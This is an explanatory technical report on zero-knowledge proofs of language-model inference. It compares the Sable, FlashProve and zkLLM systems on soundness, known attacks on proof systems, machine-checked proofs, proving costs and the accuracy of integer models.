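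Solberg's commitments use only hashes. The provider treats a list of $n$ numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at $2n$ points, and puts the results in a Merkle tree. Ordinary spot checks rarely find one false activation among thousands. This encoding solves that problem because two different polynomials with $n$ coefficients agree at fewer than $n$ points, so changing even one number in the list changes more than half of the encoded values.

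To prove the result of folding the list, the provider also folds the encoded values repeatedly, committing to the shorter versions until only a few values remain. The verifier then opens random positions and checks that each version follows from the one before. A false claim passes the check at each position with probability at most about 0.717, so checking 153 positions reduces its chance of passing them all to 2<sup>-73</sup>.

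Hash-based proofs are large because the verifier has to see the values at all those positions. Sable stores its data in columns of up to $2^{23}$ numbers, and for each position it opens four 4-byte values from every column. This adds 2,448 bytes to the proof per column. The 33 billion weights of Qwen2.5-32B need at least 3,900 columns, which add about 9.6 MB before counting any activations or Merkle hashes. However, hash-based proofs let the provider compute with small numbers, which is fast, and they do not depend on elliptic curves.

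### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends a random number after every message from the provider. Solberg's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens needs about 510,000 such numbers, and only a verifier who took part would have reason to trust the result. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this interaction by replacing each random number with a hash of everything the provider has sent up to that point. The provider can then compute the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes.

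The repeated attempts that make this technique risky for spot checks are much less of a threat to Sable, whose soundness error is 2<sup>-103</sup>. A provider that computed 2<sup>70</sup> hashes, more than a billion trillion, would have about one chance in eight billion of getting a false proof accepted. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that the provider has to solve for each attempt before it learns which 153 positions to open. The puzzle takes about a billion hashes and lowers the soundness error from 2<sup>-73</sup> to 2<sup>-103</sup>.

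The hash must cover the claim as well as the messages. The forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* explains that if a system leaves part of the claim out, a provider can compute the challenge first and then choose that part to suit the challenge. Several real systems have had this flaw. In one, auditors found that the verifier derived its last challenge without hashing the final part of the proof, so an attacker could forge a proof of any statement. Sable hashes the prompt, the reply, the sampling settings, the customer's number, the commitment to the weights and a digest of every other constant in the model.

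### Adding zero knowledge

The messages described so far leak information. In the sumcheck example, the coefficients 5, 12 and 6 depend on the secret lists, and a verifier who collected enough such numbers could start solving for the entries.

A standard remedy is to mask the messages with random polynomials. Before the sumcheck starts, the provider commits to a random polynomial and announces its total. The verifier picks a random multiplier, and the provider proves the sum of the real polynomial and the multiplied mask. If the mask in the first round is $40+9X+77X^2$ and the multiplier is 3, the provider sends

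$$(5+12X+6X^2)+3(40+9X+77X^2)\equiv 24+39X+35X^2 \pmod{101}$$

The mask's total is 65, so the verifier expects $28+3\times 65\equiv 21$, which matches $24+98\equiv 21$. Any other polynomial with this total was equally likely, so the message reveals nothing about the lists.

The commitments need masking too, because opening them can reveal the weights. Sable omits this masking, and each of its proofs opens the encoded weights at 153 random places. Any half of the encoded values is enough to reconstruct a column by linear algebra. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs, a customer who had kept them all could recover every weight of a model the provider meant to keep closed.

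A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into each column before encoding it. The opened values then reveal nothing, as long as they are fewer than the random numbers. This limits how many times a provider can reuse a commitment. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove at most 688,127 batches of requests with one commitment to the weights.

Masking need not slow the provider much. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, has an overhead of only about 3%. Proving that a masking scheme works can be harder. Song masks the proofs in FlashProve-Next, but has not yet found a simulator for the version that combines many checks into one, so that version has not been proved to be zero-knowledge.

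### Missing constraints and sums that wrap around

A proof shows only that the provider's numbers satisfy the equations written for the proof system. If one equation is missing, a provider may be able to satisfy the rest with false numbers. Testing with honest providers won't reveal the missing equation, because correct numbers pass with or without it.

Suppose a step has to select one of two activations, 3 or 5. The provider supplies a number $b$, and the proof uses $(1-b)\times 3+b\times 5$, which is 3 when $b=0$ and 5 when $b=1$. Without another constraint, $b$ could be any number in the field, and $b=48$ would give 99. Adding the equation $b(1-b)=0$ restricts $b$ to 0 or 1. Sable selects entries this way when it has to show that a row's scale is no larger than necessary, and Solberg points out that without the restriction on $b$, a provider could make the selected value anything it liked.

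Other errors arise because a field cannot distinguish a number from the same number plus $p$. When Sable normalizes a vector, it starts from the sum of the squares of its entries. Its table of square roots covers only numbers from $2^{14}$ up to $2^{16}$, so the provider first multiplies or divides the sum by a power of two to bring it into range. If the sum is 130,050, an honest provider divides it by 4. A dishonest one could multiply it by $2^{14}$:

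$$130{,}050\times 16{,}384=2{,}130{,}739{,}200=p+32{,}767$$

Modulo $p$ this is 32,767, which is in the table's range. The proof would then use about 2 as the sum of squares and 1.4 as the vector's length instead of 361, making the normalized activations about 255 times too large. Solberg prevents this with one more lookup, which lets the provider scale up only sums below $2^{16}$.

Such gaps are easy to leave by accident. While Solberg was developing Sable, a randomized search found false values that passed another of its rounding steps, so the finished system includes an extra bound and a test for them. Solberg proves on paper that no equation in Sable can wrap around and that every step accepts exactly one answer. The argument assumes all the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for an open model by recomputing the commitment. The provider of a closed model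 would have to prove it once per release, and Solberg has not built that proof.

Larger primes reduce the risk of wrapping, since a 256-bit field has room for any number that occurs in a transformer. Solberg's smaller field makes arithmetic faster but requires extra bounds.

### A false proof that works with any hash function

A proof system with all the right equations can still fail at the Fiat–Shamir step. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives a random answer to each new input. But a real hash function is a short program, so the computation being proved can run it too. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) use this in *How to Prove False Statements* to break a standard proof system that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment.

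The attack starts with a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, that takes a secret input $w$. The circuit treats $w$ as the digest of some circuit, computes a commitment to $w$, and hashes $w$, the commitment and the output (0, 0) together. The result, $\gamma$, is what the verifier's first challenge would be if a provider claimed this output was correct. The circuit then outputs $\gamma$ and $\gamma-1$. These can never both be 0, so the claim that some input produces (0, 0) is false.

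The dishonest provider makes this claim anyway, using the digest of the attacking circuit itself as $w$. A circuit cannot contain its own digest, because inserting it would change the digest, but it can receive it as an input. Now $\gamma$ equals the real challenge $r$. The verifier checks the output by folding it with $r$, and the true output folds to

$$(1-r)\gamma+r(\gamma-1)=\gamma-r=0$$

If the hash is 37, for instance, the outputs are 37 and 36, and $(1-37)\times 37+37\times 36=0$. The false output (0, 0) also folds to 0, so the verifier can't tell it from (37, 36), and the provider completes the rest of the proof honestly. The attack succeeds every time, with any hash function.

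This circuit is obviously strange, but the researchers extend the attack to ordinary computations. Given almost any circuit and any false output, they can build a second circuit that computes the same function but lets a provider prove the false output. Running the second circuit on test inputs would not reveal the attack, so the security of a circuit depends on how it is written as well as what it computes.

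The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls idealized models such as the random oracle "bogus" because they can give people confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. That is harsh, since many systems with security proofs in these models have no known attack. But earlier examples of this failure involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail, while close variants of the protocol in this attack were in use. Khovratovich and colleagues informed the company Polyhedra, which added countermeasures to its proof system, Expander.

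The attack needs a circuit that can compute the hash function and the commitment, a secret input large enough to hold the digest, and a protocol that does not commit to the intermediate values. A verifier of neural networks can prevent most of these conditions. Solberg requires the description of the network to come from a public registry, never from the provider, and Sable commits to intermediate activations in every layer. Sable does use GKR to add up the fractions in its lookups, but Khovratovich and colleagues don't think their attack applies there because the task is so simple and standardized.

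The attack is a slightly greater concern for closed models. One version uses a harmless general-purpose circuit and hides the malicious program in the committed data. A provider of a closed model chooses its own weights, which are also committed data, but it is far from clear that a transformer's layers could compute a cryptographic hash in the required form. The researchers suggest keeping the circuit too shallow to compute the hash and committing to more intermediate values. They know of no attack on systems that do this, but they also have no proof that such systems are safe.

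### What a machine-checked proof covers

These security arguments are long and few people are qualified to check them, so some developers write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Song's Lean files for FlashProve-Next contain 696 definitions and theorems, with no steps left as placeholders. They cover the soundness of each round, token sampling and attention masking, among other parts. Solberg reports that Lean proofs establish the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of Anthropic's FlashProve protocol.

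Sable has only a paper proof, and no published theorem quite covers one of its steps. Its hash-based commitment combines columns of different lengths and skips every second folding commitment, and Solberg argues for this combination by chaining together results about simpler cases. The error of this step is about 2<sup>-164</sup>, so the argument could be off by a large factor without affecting the total error. A machine check of the argument could still be useful, and Solberg lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

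Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions and definitions, but people still have to judge whether those are right. VEIL depends on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, and Dalal used Anthropic's Claude to formalize its main theorems before anyone had peer-reviewed them. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from the paper's assumptions, but not a substitute for review. The system that Khovratovich and colleagues broke also had a valid proof in the random oracle model. Lean would have confirmed that proof, and the attack would still have worked.

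According to Solberg, Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol in Lean but only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that carry it out. A mistake in the verifier's program is the most dangerous kind, because it could make the verifier accept false proofs. If the program omits one hash comparison, for example, the theorem about the protocol still holds but no longer applies to the program. Song's Lean files include verifiers that can run, which narrows the gap between the proof and the software, but there is also a faster verifier in Rust, and a proof about the Lean verifiers does not automatically apply to it.

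Bugs in the provider's program cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but they can make honest proofs fail, which wastes the provider's time. They can also leak the weights. For example, if the program used the same random mask for two proofs, a customer could remove the mask by subtracting one message from the other, and both proofs would still pass every check.

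## What zero-knowledge proofs of inference cost

A provider who proves its replies commits to the model's weights once, then uses GPU time and a lot of memory to generate each proof. The customer has to download and check each proof. Comparisons between systems are badly wrong when they mix up these requirements, as happened with one of the first systems to prove a large language model's inference.

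### How 13 minutes became 23 days

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), not the team behind SVIP, built zkLLM and tested it on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The TOPLOC paper (Ong et al.) cites zkLLM as evidence that cryptographic proofs are too slow for language models. It reports that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to generate a proof for Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to check it, then multiplies both times by the 2,000 tokens of a long reply to get 23 days of proving and 18 days of checking.

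zkLLM's own results table gives these numbers different labels. The 986 seconds is the time to commit to the weights, which the provider does once per model. The 803 seconds is the time to generate a proof, and verification takes 3.95 seconds. The proof also covers a text of 2,048 tokens, not a single token, so the cost per token is

$$\frac{803\ \text{s}}{2{,}048} \approx 0.39\ \text{s}$$

At that rate, 2,000 tokens take about 13 minutes to prove and 4 seconds to check. The TOPLOC paper overstates the proving time by a factor of about 2,500 and the checking time by a factor of about 400,000.

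With exact integer arithmetic, the provider can prove the finished text in a single pass, so there is no need to multiply by the number of tokens. Even if the provider had to prove every decode pass separately, 2,000 verifications would take about two hours, not 18 days.

Thirteen minutes is probably a slight underestimate for a real reply, because the zkLLM experiments ran existing web texts through the models, so the timings do not include a proof that the provider chose the tokens correctly. Sun and colleagues say their proof covers the entire inference process, but Gailly and colleagues, who built the later system DeepProve, describe zkLLM as focused on particular components such as softmax.

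zkLLM's proving time grew much more slowly than the models did. A model with 125 million parameters took 73.9 seconds, and one from the same family with 13 billion, about 100 times as many, took 713. Bigger matrices make better use of the GPU, and part of the work depends on the length of the text more than on the number of weights. Extrapolating in proportion from a small model would therefore have overstated the cost of the large one about tenfold.

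### Small models and whole replies

The next systems worked with smaller models, and their speeds are harder to compare. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds to prove inference by the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a 16-core processor without a GPU. Solberg, who collected this figure, does not convert it to a time per token because the zkGPT paper doesn't state the number of tokens. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. If each token needed its own 21.8-second proof, a 500-token reply would take about three hours to prove.

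DeepProve, published at the security conference CCS 2026, proves every token of the reply. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a model from Google's Gemma 3 family, so a 500-token reply takes about three minutes for GPT-2 and six for the Gemma model. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues report a speed-up of 20 to 60 times over earlier systems. The upper end is close to the 63-fold speed-up of DeepProve's GPT-2 rate over zkGPT, if zkGPT's 21.8 seconds is taken as the time to prove one token.

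DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per token for GPT-2, close to zkLLM's 0.39 for Llama 2 13B, a model at least eight times as large as any version of GPT-2. The speeds alone therefore do not show that proving a model of a given size now takes less computation, and DeepProve's main advance is in what the proof covers. When Gailly and colleagues split the work among several machines, the speed rose to 1,855 tokens a minute. Splitting the work shortens the wait and reduces the memory each machine needs, but it does not necessarily reduce the total computation.

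Timings for part of a model understate the cost of proving a full inference. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post that reviews published timings, reports that Wang's NanoZK takes about 6.3 seconds to prove one feed-forward block, or about 43 seconds including setup. Checking that proof takes 22 milliseconds. A complete proof must cover the feed-forward block in every layer, plus the attention blocks. At 6.3 seconds each, proving 32 feed-forward blocks one after another would take about 202 seconds. Dividing them among several machines would shorten the wait but not the total computing time.

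noze also discusses a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu, Fang, Wang and colleagues, which gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, noze calculates, a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours. This looks hopeless beside zkLLM's 0.39 seconds, but the 150 seconds is for a single processor core and zkLLM used a data-centre GPU. The calculation also assumes that the cost per token stays the same however many tokens one proof covers, which noze acknowledges nobody has measured for this system.

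### FlashProve and Sable

The table compares zkLLM with two systems that appeared by November 2026 and work with much larger models. To account for differences in model size and text length, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which gives a figure in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter count includes only the parameters that each token uses.

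| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used per token | 13B | 16.2B | 32.5B |
| GPU | A100, 40 GB | H100, 80 GB | RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB |
| Tokens per request | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| What the proof covers | a forward pass | one greedy token, by default | the whole reply, with sampling |
| Weights hidden | yes | yes | no |
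| One-time commitment | 16 minutes | 39 minutes | not included in timings |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s for 24 requests | 92.5 s |
| Picoseconds per parameter and token | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Proof size | 0.19 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Verification | 4 s | 17–21 s | 19 s |
| Main memory | – | 260–290 GB | 108 GB |

By this measure, the cost of proving fell by a factor of 40 to 50 in about two and a half years. Some of the drop came from faster GPUs. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and runs them at a higher speed. The newer systems also replaced zkLLM's elliptic curves and 254-bit numbers with hashes and 31-bit or 64-bit numbers, which are much faster to compute with. This change made the proofs 100 to 750 times as large.

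### What FlashProve's 110 tokens per second means

Anthropic released FlashProve as an open-source prototype on 2 November 2026 and demonstrated it on a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the system's speed to three design choices. The amount of work depends only on the roughly 17 billion parameters, out of 400 billion, that each token uses. The provider proves requests in batches after it has answered them. The weights stay in the computer's main memory and pass through the GPU a few layers at a time, so a single GPU is enough.

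Proving requests in batches uses less GPU time per request, but each proof takes longer to arrive. With 24 requests in a batch, FlashProve processes 111 tokens a second and takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request. A full 1,024-token request proved alone runs at 17.4 tokens a second and takes about 59 seconds, more than six times as much GPU time. A batch of 64 is slightly more efficient, at 123 tokens a second, but takes almost nine minutes and, according to the project's guide, is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

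These speeds count all the tokens the model processes, including the prompt. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one choice of token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 therefore certifies 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. To check every token of a 500-token reply this way, a customer would need 500 proofs, which would require 77 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of downloads. Checking the proofs one after another would take more than two hours.

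An optional setting in FlashProve checks every token of a finished reply in one proof, but it uses a looser test than whether each token was the most likely one. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, so a provider that serves replies at a normal temperature cannot prove that it drew the tokens fairly. If the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened text still passes as complete. Solberg designed Sable to cover all these cases and has an interest in pointing them out, but they are factual differences in what the two systems prove.

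The 1,024-token limit also rules out many documents and most work by AI agents, whose prompts often include long instructions and the results of earlier steps.

The one-time commitment adds little to the cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one 39-minute commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. This is consistent with the limit of 688,127 batches, which would hold 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A provider who proved requests one at a time would reach the limit after 688,127 requests. With full batches, one GPU would take almost five years to use up a commitment. A thousand GPUs would take less than two days, but they would still spend only a small part of their time on new commitments.

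### What Sable's 92.5 seconds covers

A Sable proof covers every generated token, the rule for ending the reply, and random sampling from a seed that the provider did not choose. Checking the sampling adds almost no overhead. When Solberg raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the proof grew by 0.08 MiB and the proving time did not measurably change. These tests generated only 16 tokens after a prompt of about 4,080 tokens, but proving time depends mostly on the combined length of the prompt and reply, and very little on the reply's share of it.

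Solberg tested three workloads with Qwen2.5-32B. The cost assumes a rental price of $2.50 an hour for the GPU.

| Text in one proof | Proving time | Proof size | Verification | GPU memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 36.8 GiB | 6.4 cents |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s | 63.5 GiB | 17.6 cents |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | 71.8 GiB | 28 cents |

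Proving four separate sequences takes less than four times as long as proving one, because they share the work on the weights. One long sequence with the same total number of tokens takes 57% longer than the four short ones, because attention makes four times as many comparisons between tokens in the long sequence.

The times leave out work that the provider does only occasionally. Besides committing to the weights, the provider has to compile the GPU programs, which takes about 24 minutes per machine. The first proof after the prover starts takes 103 seconds instead of 92.5. This extra time matters little if the provider runs the prover continuously.

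Memory is a harder limit, because the intermediate values for a 16,384-token proof take up several terabytes, far more than the computer can hold. Sable therefore saves only the activations at the boundaries between layers and recomputes everything else as needed, so it computes each layer's values three times in total. Even so, proving one 32,000-token sequence or eight 4,096-token sequences exceeded the GPU's 96 GB of memory.

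Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from Sable than from FlashProve. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, yet Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, not much less than for Qwen2.5-32B. That is 6.3 picoseconds per token for each parameter used, about 11 times FlashProve's figure. Solberg attributes this partly to attention and to the commitment to all the weights, neither of which shrinks when a token uses fewer experts. FlashProve's figure is also lower because it was measured on shorter texts, and attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens.

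Sable covers more than FlashProve but, unlike FlashProve, does not provide zero knowledge. If the 3% overhead that Dalal reports for VEIL applied to Sable, hiding the weights would add only about three seconds to the 92.5. The larger obstacle is that nobody has built the zero-knowledge part of Sable yet.

The prover could probably be made faster. Before building it, Solberg estimated from the GPU's specifications that a 4,096-token proof would take about 38 seconds. Much of the difference between that estimate and the measured time comes from thousands of steps that are too short to keep the GPU busy. Several of the largest improvements during development came from removing such delays rather than from new cryptography. For example, recording the GPU's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others cut a full proof from 133 to 106 seconds.

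### How many times the cost of serving

The most quoted figure for FlashProve is its overhead, the ratio of proving time to the time needed to run the model normally. Accounts disagree about the baseline for a normal run. Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU in general and 94 times at the heaviest load tested, compared with the serving program vLLM running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Razzaq describes the same comparison as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of "plain vLLM inference". Song gives 71 to 93 times and says the baseline is prefill alone.

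If the baseline includes only prefill, which is much faster than decode, the ratio overstates the overhead for a request whose reply the server generated token by token.

The numbers fit Song's description better. At 72 to 94 times FlashProve's speed, vLLM would process about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens a second on each GPU. In Solberg's tests, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B prefilled 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, or 8,900 a second, but generated only 542 a second when decoding 32 replies together. The models and GPUs differ, but the gap between the two phases is 16-fold, so there is little doubt that the FlashProve baseline resembles prefill.

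The overhead for a whole request then depends on how long the reply is relative to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill at three to five times the speed of decode. With nine prompt tokens for every reply token, as in the usage data that Cankaya cites, FlashProve's overhead would be about 51 to 78 times. If prompts and replies were equally long, it would be about 24 to 47 times. These rough estimates use FlashProve's speed in tokens processed. The overhead per certified token would be far higher under the default setting, which checks only one token in each text.

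Solberg reports two baselines for Sable. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own serving program, and about 90 times as long as running a faster 8-bit version in SGLang. The second comparison is more useful to a provider deciding whether to offer proofs, because without them it would serve the faster version.

A slow baseline can make a proof system look better than it is. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17-fold, mainly because Solberg's serving program takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token of that model. Against prefill alone, the overhead is 41-fold. Using a baseline that serves one request at a time has a similar effect. SGLang would need about 21 seconds to answer a single request to Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens. A Sable proof of that text should take about 104 seconds, only five times as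 long. But when SGLang handles 32 such requests together, each uses 1.4 seconds of GPU time, and the same proof takes 74 times as long.

Comparing prices avoids some of these problems. Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so proving the output of a 32-billion-parameter open model costs more than buying the same amount of text from one of the most capable closed models.

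The customer can pick replies at random after receiving them and ask for proofs of only those, because the provider can no longer change the text. If the customer picks one reply in a hundred, the average overhead falls from 90 times the computation used for serving to 0.9 times. A provider who used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies would be unable to prove about a tenth of the ones picked. The provider needs to store only the prompts, replies and sampling settings until the customer chooses. Random checking works with Sable because its proof covers the whole reply. It would be much weaker with FlashProve's default setting, which would leave most of each chosen reply unchecked.

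### When checking takes longer than running the model

Cryptographers usually aim for proofs that are much faster to check than the original computation is to repeat. Sable does not achieve this in elapsed time for a verifier with a good GPU. Solberg's serving program runs the 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, while checking the proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Sable is meant for open models, so anyone with the weights and a similar GPU can rerun the integer model ten times as fast as they can check the proof, and get an equally exact answer.

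A verifier without a GPU can still check the proof, which requires downloading 141 MB instead of about 33 GB of weights. Checking also becomes faster relative to rerunning the model as texts get longer. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens makes rerunning take five times as long, but checking takes only about twice as long. Customers cannot rerun a closed model like those Anthropic sells, so even a slow check gives them evidence they could not otherwise get.

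The compiled part of Sable's verifier takes only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds of checking time, and most of the rest goes to Python code that handles 1.37 million separate messages. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds, still longer than rerunning the model on the GPU.

FlashProve's C++ verifier checks a proof in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. A customer with many proofs would therefore check them faster by giving each thread its own proof, if the computer has enough memory. Anthropic also supplies a slower verifier written in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A customer could use the C++ verifier routinely and the Lean one to settle disputes.

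Proof size is a bigger obstacle to attaching a proof to every reply. A thousand tokens of English take up about 4 KB, so FlashProve's 18.8 MB proof is more than 4,000 times as large as the text it certifies. Customers must also download a 6.5 MB commitment, but only once. At 100 megabits per second, a FlashProve proof takes about 1.5 seconds to download, and a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes about 11 seconds.

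Solberg has reduced the proof for 4,096 tokens from 360 MiB to 134.8 MiB, mainly by packing data into fewer columns and sharing Merkle hashes. The next step would be recursion, in which the provider runs the verifier and proves that it accepted the large proof, so the customer receives only the second, much smaller proof. Verifying a 4,096-token proof takes about 4.2 million hash operations, and Solberg's measurements suggest that proving these would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the original proving time. Proving the rest of the verifier's arithmetic would add more time. Solberg has not yet built that part or the zero-knowledge layers that would hide the weights.

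## Proving the computation that was actually served

zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable all certify the output of an integer model, so a provider can rely on them only if it serves that model instead of the usual floating-point one. Otherwise it will often have nothing true to prove, because the claim names the exact text and a single token on which the two models disagree makes it false. Even if they disagreed at only 1% of positions, fewer than one 500-token reply in a hundred would match from start to finish.

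### How far the integer models differ

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the 16-bit originals, and included FP8 versions to show how much ordinary 8-bit compression changes a model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so higher is worse. The text here was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Agreement is the share of positions where a version's most likely next token matches the original's.

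| Model | Version | Perplexity | Agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
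| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different token at 13.7% of positions, three times as often as the FP8 version. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text from WikiText-2. FlashProve's figures come from a different model, so they don't show that its conversion is more accurate than Sable's. Anthropic reports no task benchmark for FlashProve's conversion.

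When the integer model chooses a different token from the original, its choice is often no worse. On WikiText-2, the top choice of the original Qwen2.5-32B matches the article's next token 62.0% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Sable's integer version. The integer model changes 13.7% of the choices but loses only 1.6 percentage points of correct predictions. At most of the changed positions, either both guesses are wrong or a gain in one place offsets a loss in another. Small errors mainly change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied, and in an ordinary reply both may be good continuations.

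An early change can still alter the rest of a reply. Qwen3-32B sometimes opens its answers to mathematics problems by thinking aloud. The Sable version did this in 527 of 1,319 answers, compared with 92 for the original. The Sable version got 89.2% of those 527 answers right, compared with 94.2% of its answers that went straight to the solution. Solberg attributes most of this model's loss of accuracy on GSM8K to the change of style.

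Serving the integer model also takes more GPU time when the server is busy. Running Qwen2.5-32B on one request at a time, Solberg's program generates 27.5 tokens a second, slightly more than SGLang does with the FP8 version. With 32 requests at once, it generates 213 tokens a second over the whole job and SGLang generates 366, so the provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs.

### Choosing precision for the proof

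More precise numbers would narrow the accuracy gap, but they can make the proof slower. Solberg removed 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B by storing its queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8. Sable can't prove that version yet, and Solberg estimates that the extra bits would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B without slowing the proof.

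In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) varied the precision of the weights, activations and lookup tables in nine language models and measured proving costs with an extended version of DeepProve. Accuracy depended much more on the precision of the activations than on that of the weights, which fits Solberg's result for queries and keys. In several large models, the worst losses came from the lookup table for the inverse square root used in normalization, and enlarging that table alone brought accuracy almost back to normal.

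Using fewer bits did not speed up proofs proportionally, so a provider can't simply choose the smallest format that is accurate enough. Yoon and colleagues also recommend fixing every scale before the proof, because choosing scales while the model runs adds equations. Sable nevertheless picks a scale for each row of activations at run time and proves that it was the smallest that fits. The accuracy that Yoon and colleagues report may be somewhat too high, since their simulations leave attention scores and several other steps in floating point.

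### Checking native tensors against a rounding bound

Song designed FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, so that a provider could keep serving a closed model in its normal format. It combines the recordings and spot checks described earlier with a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The commitment also contains a "rounding contract", which states how large an error each GPU operation may make.
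2. While the model runs, the server records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step, along with other tensors that connect the steps. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this comes to 0.82 MB per token.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to the recording. A hash of the commitment, or a seed from the customer, then selects random blocks of computation and random tokens.
4. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output lies within the permitted distance of the exact result for the recorded inputs. For each selected token, it proves that the sampling rule could have chosen that token, given the possible rounding errors.

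The customer never sees the tensors or learns which blocks the proof checks.

The permitted distance depends on the numbers being added. For a matrix product stored in BF16, it is approximately

$$r = h\,2^{-24}\sum_i |a_i b_i| + 2^{-8}\,|v|$$

where $v$ is the exact result and $h$ limits how many roundings can affect any one term. In Song's tests, $h$ was 128 for a sum of 1,024 products. Suppose the positive products add up to 300 and the negative ones to −299. The result is 1, and the permitted error is about 0.0046 for the additions and 0.0039 for storing the result, or 0.0085 in total. If the products cancelled further, to 0.01, the permitted error would still be about 0.0046, almost half the result and far more than a fixed tolerance of 1% would allow.

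Checking whole layers this way would be useless, because a worst-case bound grows enormously over several operations. For one small model, the typical bound for a layer was 7 × 10<sup>87</sup> times the change the layer makes. Bounds for single operations are much tighter, typically between 0.4% and 2.9% of the output.

### How a refusal to prove leaks information

Song chose worst-case bounds even though the limits Yao and colleagues measured are much narrower. An honest computation might occasionally exceed a measured limit, and the provider would then be unable to produce a proof. That failure would depend on hidden activations, so it would reveal information about them to the customer.

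An attacker could search for prompts that provoke refusals and use them to learn about the model. Even a refusal rate of one in 2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million, would be too high. Someone who sent 2<sup>20</sup> requests would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and a simulator without the weights could not know which prompt should cause it, so the system would not be zero-knowledge. Declaring a service outage whenever a proof failed would not help, because it would reveal the same information.

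Integer models don't automatically avoid this problem. Sable does not produce a proof if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. This didn't happen on any of the 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text that Solberg tried, or on 160 sequences designed to cause it. With an open model, anyone can rerun the computation to confirm that a missing proof was justified. With a closed model, a missing proof would leak information about the model's intermediate values.

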